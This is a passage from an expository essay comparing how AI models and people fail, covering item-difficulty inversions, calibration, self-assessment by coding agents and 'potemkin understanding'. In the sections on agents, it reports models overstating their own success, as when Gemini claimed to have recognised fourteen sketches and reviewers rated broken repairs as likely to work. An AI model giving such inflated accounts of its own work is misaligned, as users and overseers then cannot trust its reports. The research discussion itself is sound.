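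The models followed the human order of difficulty to some extent, making more mistakes on harder items. But on most tasks they made some mistakes even on the easiest items. Newer and larger models had improved a lot, but mainly on the hard items, so they still failed some easy ones. These models are now old, but the paper matters here because it compares items within one kind of task.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on math word problems with one irrelevant clause added to each. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, with five of Sunday's kiwis being small. The correct total is 190, but models often subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The added clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent.

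Children do something similar. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated his age from the numbers of animals. Pupils expect every number in a school problem to have a use, and models trained on school problems could easily acquire the same habit. But those children could not do advanced mathematics. An irrelevant clause makes a problem somewhat harder for people too, so a model's errors are evidence of a different order of difficulty only if the same model solves problems that people find even harder.

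### Counting inversions

Test theory can measure this by counting inversions, which are pairs of items where someone fails the easier one and passes the harder one. Suppose a test has five items, numbered from easiest to hardest, and someone passes three. If they pass items 1, 2 and 3, there are no inversions. If they pass items 3, 4 and 5 instead, they fail two items that are easier than all three they passed, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 inversions, the most possible for that score.

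| Items passed | Inversions | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 |

Someone who passes r of n items can have at most r × (n − r) inversions. Dividing the number of inversions by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1 that lets us compare test-takers with different scores. Psychologists call such measures person-fit statistics and use them to find people who guessed or copied. More elaborate versions give an inversion more weight if the two items differ greatly in difficulty.

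Some inversions are normal. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, assumes that

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone with an ability of 0 passes an item of difficulty −2 about 88 percent of the time and an item of difficulty +1 about 27 percent of the time. By luck alone, they will fail the easier item and pass the harder one about 3 percent of the time. An unusual mind should therefore fail easier items while passing harder ones more often than luck would produce.

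### Chatbots and students on the same tests

In an early attempt to apply this to AI, the chemist Ken Hanson and the engineer Ben Sorenson gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 questions from chemistry exams. According to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard one right. Its overall scores were indistinguishable from students'.

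*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with students on a chemistry test and on the mathematical part of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. On both tests and by all four measures used, all three chatbots fitted the human order of question difficulty significantly worse than the students did. One measure was the share of possible inversions, which are cases of missing an easier question while getting a harder one right. Judging by the paper's statistics for that measure, a chatbot's answer sheet fitted worse than a randomly chosen student's about 96 percent of the time in chemistry and about 83 percent of the time on the entrance exam.

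These figures need some qualification. Twenty attempts by one chatbot are more like one student taking the test twenty times than like twenty students. The chatbots also had to give only their final answers, although models often do better when they write out their reasoning. Some questions included pictures, so some of the inversions may come from the weakness in vision that other tests had found. Strugatski and Alexandron point out that learning disabilities can produce poor fit in people, so a pattern that is rare among students is not necessarily unique to AI.

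The same group later published the success rate for each chemistry question in Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. This time they pooled the three chatbots with their successors, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Four of the 22 questions show the contrast best:

| Question | Students who were right | Chatbot attempts that were right |
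| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' success rates correlate at −0.07, so knowing which questions students found hard did not help predict which ones the chatbots would miss. The success rates of two random halves of the 931 students would correlate at about 0.99. Chemistry students with a different syllabus would match them less closely, but it is hard to imagine that their order of difficulty would be unrelated.

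A single chemistry test could be a special case, and in mathematics the order of difficulty for models is closer to the order for people. *RIDE* (2025) compares human difficulty ratings of competition problems with how often models solve them, and finds a correlation of −0.52. Models therefore fail more often on problems that people consider harder, though with many exceptions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) covered more subjects in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the Rasch model to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, based on the results of more than 4,000 AI models on each benchmark. They then compared this ranking with human indicators of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The highest, 0.56, was with answer length in one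 set of mathematics problems. However, most of these indicators are poor substitutes for counting how many people succeed, and they don't agree well with one another. The chemistry results are therefore better evidence, even though they come from only 22 questions.

### Coconuts and diagnoses

People can also fail at something easier than what they have just done. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), by Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann, describes a study of five street vendors, aged 9 to 15, in Recife, Brazil. Interviewers first acted as customers and asked what purchases would cost, and the children got 98 percent of these sums right. Later the interviewers gave them a formal test with the same or similar numbers. The children solved 74 percent of the problems that came with a story, but only 37 percent of the bare sums.

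A 12-year-old who sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each correctly worked out that four cost 140 by adding 35 to the price of three, which he knew. On paper, he got 200 for 35 × 4 because he added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of afterwards.

The sample was small, with only five children. They used different methods in the two places and had learned one of them badly, but they did not become worse at arithmetic when they sat down at a table. Their failures are surprising only if we assume they had a single ability called arithmetic. Anyone who knew how the boy carried digits could predict many of his other mistakes.

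Well-trained adults make errors too. In 1978 Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes out positive in 5 percent of healthy people. They asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false positives and one real case, so the answer is about 2 percent. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95 percent.

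This error does not count as an inversion, even though the arithmetic is simple and the subject is part of a doctor's work, because most other people also get the question wrong. When researchers define difficulty by how many people succeed, a question that nearly everyone gets wrong is hard by definition, so people as a group can never fail an easy task.

Chess provides a better example of an inversion in an expert. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move in a match against the program Deep Fritz. Most club players would have seen the threat, yet he was playing at a level that very few people reach. But nobody thinks he would have missed it ten times out of ten, as 33 models did with the car wash.

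### Easy for whom

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was much easier to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing a cup feels effortless because people are unaware of the enormous amount of work their brains do. Whether people find a task easy therefore depends as much on people as on the task.

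Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. They say people define generality by what humans can do, and then find that humans have it. They use the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to dispute the claim that people can at least specialise in anything. He is the best that human adaptation to chess has produced, yet he plays far worse than a program that is not particularly hard to write. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

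Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general in the way computers are, meaning that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but say it wouldn't matter if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. People can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they don't notice the rest.

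People fail tasks that are trivial by a machine's standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives large-scale arithmetic as an example. A cheap calculator multiplies two 12-digit numbers instantly, and hardly anyone can do so in their head. But a task that is easy for a calculator can be hard for a language model. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59 percent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. On long multiplication without tools, language models of that time were more like people than like calculators.

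The chemistry test provides a fairer example, because its questions can be ranked by how hard they were for the chatbots. Every chatbot attempt got question 20 right, and question 22 was the hardest for them. If students' answers to the two questions are independent, about 29 percent of students would fail question 20 and pass question 22. Question 7 was easier than question 17 for students, but about 33 percent of chatbot attempts would fail question 7 and pass question 17. Each group therefore looks about equally erratic when judged by the other's order of difficulty. Models also have a fairly stable order of their own, since Kordi and colleagues' ranking correctly predicted which groups of questions would be harder for models outside their sample.

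People look erratic when judged by a model's order of difficulty, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that failing easy tasks while passing hard ones is enough to prove a mind defective. But the two orders are not equally useful, because the people who decide which tasks to give a model usually rely on the human one. If a doctor trusts a model with an easy case because it solved a hard one, learning that she looks erratic by the model's standards will not help her.

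People also fail differently from models. Someone who can't multiply 12-digit numbers mentally usually knows the method and can finish the job with a pencil and enough time. They fail for lack of memory, and that limit affects all long calculations in roughly the same way. The car-wash question needs hardly any memory, and no single shortage explains why a model misses it but notices most other hidden requirements. Help does work for models too, though. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, the three models that had most often overlooked it improved the most.

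### The same question in other words

Neither Moravec's paradox nor the argument about specialisation explains away failures caused only by rewording a question. Both wordings have the same answer, so a system that gets one right and the other wrong is inconsistent, regardless of what people consider easy.

Unusual wording may make a task harder for a language model, because the model has only the words to work from. If so, its ability depends on how the task is worded, just as the young coconut seller's ability to multiply depended on being at his stall.

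Experts also respond to wording. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) gave doctors figures on the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Among doctors who saw survival rates, 84 percent preferred surgery, compared with only about half of a separate group who saw the same results as death rates. Although no doctor saw both versions, the preferences of roughly a third must have depended on the wording.

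Some apparent effects of wording on models' answers are only noise. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly seven times out of ten with the wording unchanged. If 70 percent is its true rate, two tries will disagree 42 percent of the time, and a user who rephrased the question between them would probably attribute the difference to the new wording. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly. Across seven models and three errands (washing the car, refuelling it and replacing a flat tyre), all six wordings led to the same answer in 15 of 21 cases. In the other six cases, the answer changed with the wording. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave a higher probability to driving to the tyre shop in four wordings and to walking in two.

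Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't separate AI systems from people by itself, though one might be much more sensitive than the other. Li and colleagues' pairs can't show which, because no rater saw two versions of the same scenario. A person who sees both versions is likely to recognise the question and repeat the earlier answer, while a model in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to repeat. A fair comparison would give each wording to a different group of people and test the models on each wording many times.

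## Whether people and AI systems know where they are weak

A weakness does less harm when whoever has it knows about it. Someone who is bad at arithmetic, for example, can use a calculator. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that AI systems lack this protection. The title is their name for abilities that shape what people do but leave few traces in the text and pictures that models learn from. One of these is metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own performance and changing course when it goes badly, as when a student works harder after getting a D halfway through the term. Competent adults can therefore cope with large gaps in their abilities, whereas AI systems tend not to notice theirs.

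### Three chess puzzles

The researchers' main example is a programming task. They asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page for practising three chess endgames, each of which the user could win with checkmate in one move. The models chose the positions themselves. The researchers checked whether the board worked, whether the positions were legal and whether the promised checkmates existed.

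The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with draggable pieces, but none of them completed the whole task reliably. Most often they failed by inventing impossible positions. In one, it is White's turn and Black is in check, which can't happen because a player may not end their own move in check. The page had loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake.

The researchers also worked with Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and revise its work. They repeatedly told it what was wrong, hoping it would try another approach, such as having the library test each position, but it never did.

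This shows that capable programming models can persist with a failing method when a better one is available, but not that poor self-knowledge is the reason. Claude might have rated its own chess poorly and still not checked its positions, just as people who know they spell badly often don't check their emails. Asking it beforehand how many of its positions would be legal could distinguish the two explanations. Mineault and colleagues also assume that a novice programmer would at least have checked that the puzzles worked, which is plausible, but they didn't test any novices. As a remedy, they propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, but they say that only experiments can settle whether this works.

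They find more general evidence in long tasks. If every step carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, success falls off quickly with length, so that 99 percent reliability per step leaves a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred steps. Someone who notices and repairs mistakes should do better than that. A later version of the paper fits curves to success rates from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The curves imply the following chances of success at a task ten times as long as one that the same worker completes half the time:

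| | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Constant risk of failure | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recent AI models | 1 in 28 |
| People | 1 in 5 |

Models succeed at long tasks more often than they would if their risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, and people do better still. But the human curve combines results from people of different ability. The less able fail even at short tasks and the most able finish long ones, which would flatten the curve even if nobody corrected a mistake.

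### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often someone is right, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes this from sensitivity, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The score is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random.

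Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90% on every question | 20 points | 0.5 |
| System B | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.5 |
| System C | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 |

A user who knows System A's record can simply subtract 20 points. But only System C gives any hint about which answers to check.

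Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern.

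In one set of questions, models guessed the age at which a person would die, from the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and estimated how likely the guess was to be close. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, but the real chance was 10 percent. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 81 percent and the real chance was 92 percent. The five models trained to reason at length judged their chances much better than the other six, with an average confidence of 53.5 percent across the whole set against a real chance of 54.2 percent. This test is favourable to the models because the one-year version is obviously harder, and they may have learned the official life tables in training.

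Mineault and colleagues write that people's misjudgements of themselves are often reasonable given what they know, whereas AI models consistently overestimate themselves. This overstates the difference for single questions.

### The same test for people and chatbots

Few studies give people and models the same test of self-knowledge. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five. In one, 164 people guessed what quick sketches showed, and two chatbots did the same task 30 times each. In another, 110 people answered trivia questions by choosing between "more" and "fewer", and four chatbots did the same task 100 times each. After a short practice round with feedback, the people and chatbots predicted their scores for the main round, which had no feedback. After the main round, they estimated how they had done.

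| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | Average error of the later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **20 sketches** | | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
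| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.1 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one of twenty sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised fourteen. People's estimates of their scores improved with experience, while both chatbots' estimates got worse. Carnegie Mellon University's press release on the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes trouble with such adjustments as a limitation not observed in humans.

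The trivia results contradict both. The two Claude models' estimates of their scores became more accurate after the test, while people's did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also estimated its own score much more accurately than the typical person did. Averaging people's estimates makes them look more accurate than they are, because high and low guesses cancel out.

Sensitivity was similar for the sketches, at 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. ChatGPT's confidence therefore separated its good guesses from its bad ones about as well as people's did, although its estimate of the total was far off. On the trivia questions, sensitivity was 0.50 for people and 0.65 for Sonnet, partly because people were close to guessing and had few answers to be confident about.

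### Agents at work

Self-knowledge matters more when a model works alone for a long time, as coding agents do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

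GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its losses and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had begun to act on its existing ability to judge which tasks it could do, though that ability had not improved. People avoid their weak subjects in much the same way, so at least some models can do what Mineault and colleagues find missing. However, all the models remained overconfident even after failing half the time.

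In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models could hand a task over instead of attempting it. Every model kept more tasks than it could solve, and some kept nearly every task.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished repair.

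| | Repairs that worked | Estimate after the work | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished repair didn't improve the models' estimates and may have made them less informative, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The models did become less confident as they worked. Claude's average estimated chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, but it fell at least as far for repairs that worked as for those that failed.

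Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

Neither Barkan's nor Kaddour's team tested people on the same work, but people also misjudge long projects. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Still, a student with half a thesis knows that it isn't finished, whereas the models in Kaddour's study mostly mistook broken repairs for working ones.

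### Hard for everyone, or hard for me

A model could also seem to know its own weaknesses when its confidence only reflects how hard each question is. Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. It persisted in mathematics only because some models worked out the answer before rating their confidence.

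These models therefore seem able to identify what is hard for language models in general, but not what is hard for them in particular. People know something about their own abilities, though less than one might expect. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses in 2014 and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their performance.

This is the best evidence so far that self-knowledge differs in kind between people and AI systems. But leading models resemble one another more than people resemble one another. If two models have nearly the same weaknesses, there is little difference between them for either to recognize.

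### Patients who do not know that they are paralysed

Brain damage can take away an ability and leave the person unaware of the loss, a condition the neurologist Joseph Babinski named anosognosia in 1914. Someone whose left arm and leg are paralysed after a stroke may insist that both work normally.

Unawareness of impaired movement is common soon after a stroke. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies that found it in 33 to 58 percent of stroke patients with impaired movement, and others that found it in 20 to 44 percent, depending on the time since the injury. It often disappears within three months. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* lists several older studies of damage to the left side of the brain that found lower rates, between 4 and 23 percent. Patients can also be unaware that they have lost their sight or their ability to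 form new memories.

A patient who is blind and denies it could therefore be as wrong as Gemini was in believing it had recognised fourteen sketches. But people don't seem to have such a blind spot as part of normal functioning, with no injury causing it and no recovery to follow.

Anosognosia also shows that people can lack self-knowledge in more than one way. According to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, some patients deny their paralysis in words while acting as if they knew about it, and others recognise it only when they try to move. Models may likewise hold information about their uncertainty that they do not express, because their internal probabilities for possible answers can be better calibrated than the confidence they state to users. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities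 less well calibrated, possibly because such training rewards confident answers.

### The unskilled and the unaware

Healthy people can misjudge themselves badly too. Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested university students on humour, grammar and logic for *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skills to do well, and needed those same skills to see that they had done badly.

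Critics reply that the pattern can arise even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability. If nobody knew how good they were and everyone guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by about 48 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 28. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that scores have limits, so a person with the lowest possible score can err only by guessing too high.

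*Skill and self-knowledge* used separate sets of questions to measure people's skill and how far they misjudged it, which removes one source of the artefact. The pattern remained, but differences in performance explained nearly all of it and differences in self-insight almost none. Some evidence does support Kruger and Dunning. When they taught students to solve the logic problems, the weakest students became better at recognising which of their earlier answers had been wrong.

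Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own ability. Their critics make a stronger case that skilled and unskilled people alike have only a vague idea of where they stand. Michael and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models are overconfident on hard questions. They argue that a model's confidence is a noisy guide to its accuracy, so confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

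### A separate weakness

In calibration, then, people and models differ in degree, and some models do better than people. They differ more in what happens after a failure. Someone who keeps miscounting stock at work will hear about it and remember it the next week, and may end up in another job. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so complaints about its counting don't affect later conversations until its developer retrains it or gives it a record of the complaints. Barkan's contracts suggest that some models could make use of such a record.

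This makes poor self-knowledge a separate weakness, which increases the harm done by a system's uneven abilities. Suppose two clerks are equally skilled at writing letters, and each gets 10 in 100 wrong. The first suspects 8 of her mistakes and asks a colleague to look, so 2 bad letters go out. The second suspects none, so all 10 go out. With an ordinary review, Kaddour's models were like the second clerk, giving 72 percent of failed repairs at least a 70 percent chance of working.

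### Checks from outside

Software can make up for some of this. A developer can have a chess library test every position, whether or not the model's output indicates uncertainty. People rely on similar checks. Airline pilots work through checklists because even experienced pilots forget things.

But a check only helps if somebody decides to use it. Claude Code had the chess library and didn't use it, so having a tool is less reliable than having a routine that always runs it. Many everyday questions also can't be checked with a tool like the chess library. For example, no standard program checks whether a model has recognized that the car needs to be taken to the car wash.

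Asking more models is a poor way to find out whether one of them will fail. In 87 percent of cases, the three models in Kaddour's study made the same prediction, before the work began, about whether a repair would succeed. Only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Telling a reviewing model to look for bugs helped more. One reviewer without this instruction gave a faulty repair to an online library catalogue an 85 percent chance of working because the added line looked sensible. Another, told to look for bugs, noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair 25 percent. Across all three models, the instruction cut the share of failed repairs that got a confident pass from 72 to 45 percent. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so that model became more cautious without getting better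 at telling them apart.

These reviewers could read the code but not run it, because the researchers didn't want them to see the test results. A programmer would normally run the program to check whether a repair worked.

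## Whether such failures show that general understanding is missing

When a chatbot advises someone to walk to a car wash, a common reaction is that it can't really understand what it is talking about. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Anyone who understands something can handle easy variants of it.
2. The system fails an easy variant.
3. Therefore the system does not understand it, and its successes must have another source, such as memorised answers.

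Teachers reason the same way. If they suspect that a pupil has memorized the answers to a fractions test, they change the numbers. Critics of AI often go further and conclude that the system lacks general understanding, the kind that carries over from one subject to another.

Mitchell makes most of this argument in her essay in The Yale Review but ends more cautiously. She concludes from the systems' bizarre errors and failures to generalise that any internal models of the world they have are "not like ours". The systems might still understand things in an unfamiliar way.

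She also describes systems whose successes did have another source. A 2018 neural network was good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often next to malignant lesions. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* gives another example, from a common-sense test. After a tree falls on a roof, someone has to get "it" repaired, and the model must identify what "it" refers to. It can answer correctly just because texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

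Sutskever made a broader claim in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people and calling this "a very fundamental thing". Ojha reports in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* that Sutskever likens today's models to a student who has memorised every trick for winning programming contests. A second student, who has a real gift, copes much better with open-ended work.

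Both of these students are human, so the comparison suggests a difference of degree. A system that generalises badly may also still understand something. The Yale Review quotes Sutskever as saying in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns about the world, including people's hopes and motivations. The two remarks are compatible, because a system can understand what it has practised and still apply little of it to new tasks.

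### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to show that models can pass tests without understanding. It begins with why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a subject, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

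A haiku, for example, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways: some think the middle line has 8 syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. A teacher can then check for both mistakes by asking whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku, because only someone who understands the concept will say no.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. They call a minimal set of questions S a keystone set if, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

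if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

An AI system might interpret a concept in a way that no human does. It could pass the teacher's test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, but still have the wrong concept because it also rejects every correct haiku that mentions a machine. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of that name, and conclude that human exams are valid for AI systems only if the systems misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

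That condition is stricter than necessary. A system that misunderstood haiku in some inhuman way but also accepted the 5-8-5 poem would still fail the exam. The important question is whether a system can pass the exam while misunderstanding the concept, and one can measure this.

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as genuine or not, producing examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" where the scheme needed a rhyme, and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

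The models made the following shares of mistakes on concepts they had defined correctly:

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

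The paper's figures for classifying are twice as high because it rescales them so that 100 percent corresponds to guessing. On this scale the average is 55 percent, although Mancoridis and colleagues report 44 percent in another version of the paper with the same results for each model.

The averages combine subjects with very different results. When producing examples, the models failed 71 percent of the time in game theory but only 16 percent of the time with psychological biases. But they classified examples better in game theory, getting 21 percent wrong compared with 35 percent for biases. If a model lacked a concept, it should have trouble both producing and recognising examples of it. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains part of the pattern. Some of the game theory tasks required a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of outcomes that had a certain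 property. Even someone who knows what the property is could easily get this wrong. To classify biases, models had to judge whether people posting on Reddit showed, for instance, "naive cynicism". The correct answer was the majority view of three experts, and someone who understands the term could reasonably disagree with it.

A second test measured how often nine models contradicted themselves. Each model produced examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its own texts were examples. The average rate of contradiction was 11 percent. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o and less than 2 percent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

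In a third test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. They also graded versions of the answers to which they had deliberately added a subtle error. In 31 percent of cases, the grade did not match whether the answer was supposed to be correct. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But it is a lower bound only if every mismatch reflects a misunderstanding, and some could be slips of the kind people make when they know what a third cousin is but lose count of generations.

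### What the criticisms leave standing

The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never gave people the same tasks. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, because people probably wouldn't be wrong 20 to 30 percent of the time. The post got those percentages by halving all the paper's rates, but the paper had doubled only the classification rates, so the percentages are too low for two of the tasks.

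The lack of a human comparison matters because the paper claims that no human would give such a combination of right and wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples they chose because people would not typically make those mistakes, so the examples can't show how often people would do as badly as the models overall.

There is evidence that people do have potemkin understanding of this kind. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalls students in Brazil who could state exactly how reflection polarises light. He asked them how to find the polarisation direction of a single piece of polarising film, and hinted that they should look at the light reflected from the bay outside. Nobody answered. They noticed that the light was polarised only when he told them to look at the bay through the film and turn it. Eric Mazur described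 something similar at Harvard in *Peer Instruction* (1997). Many of his students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but couldn't say what would happen to the bulbs in a simpler one when someone closed a switch.

People, too, can sometimes define a concept without being able to apply it, so this failure doesn't distinguish AI systems from them. But Feynman concluded that his students had not understood the physics, and by the same standard the models had not fully understood many of the 32 concepts.

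GPT-4o's rhyme is stranger than anything Feynman's students did, because the model could immediately detect that the words didn't rhyme. A poet who knew that would normally cross out "soft" and try again. A better comparison may be someone improvising verse aloud, who can't cross anything out.

All the models in the paper date from 2024 or early 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Models trained to reason had mixed results. They contradicted themselves much less in the second test, but in the third, the reasoning model o3-mini was wrong 33 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests on newer models, preferably with a group of people for comparison.

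### Understanding with gaps

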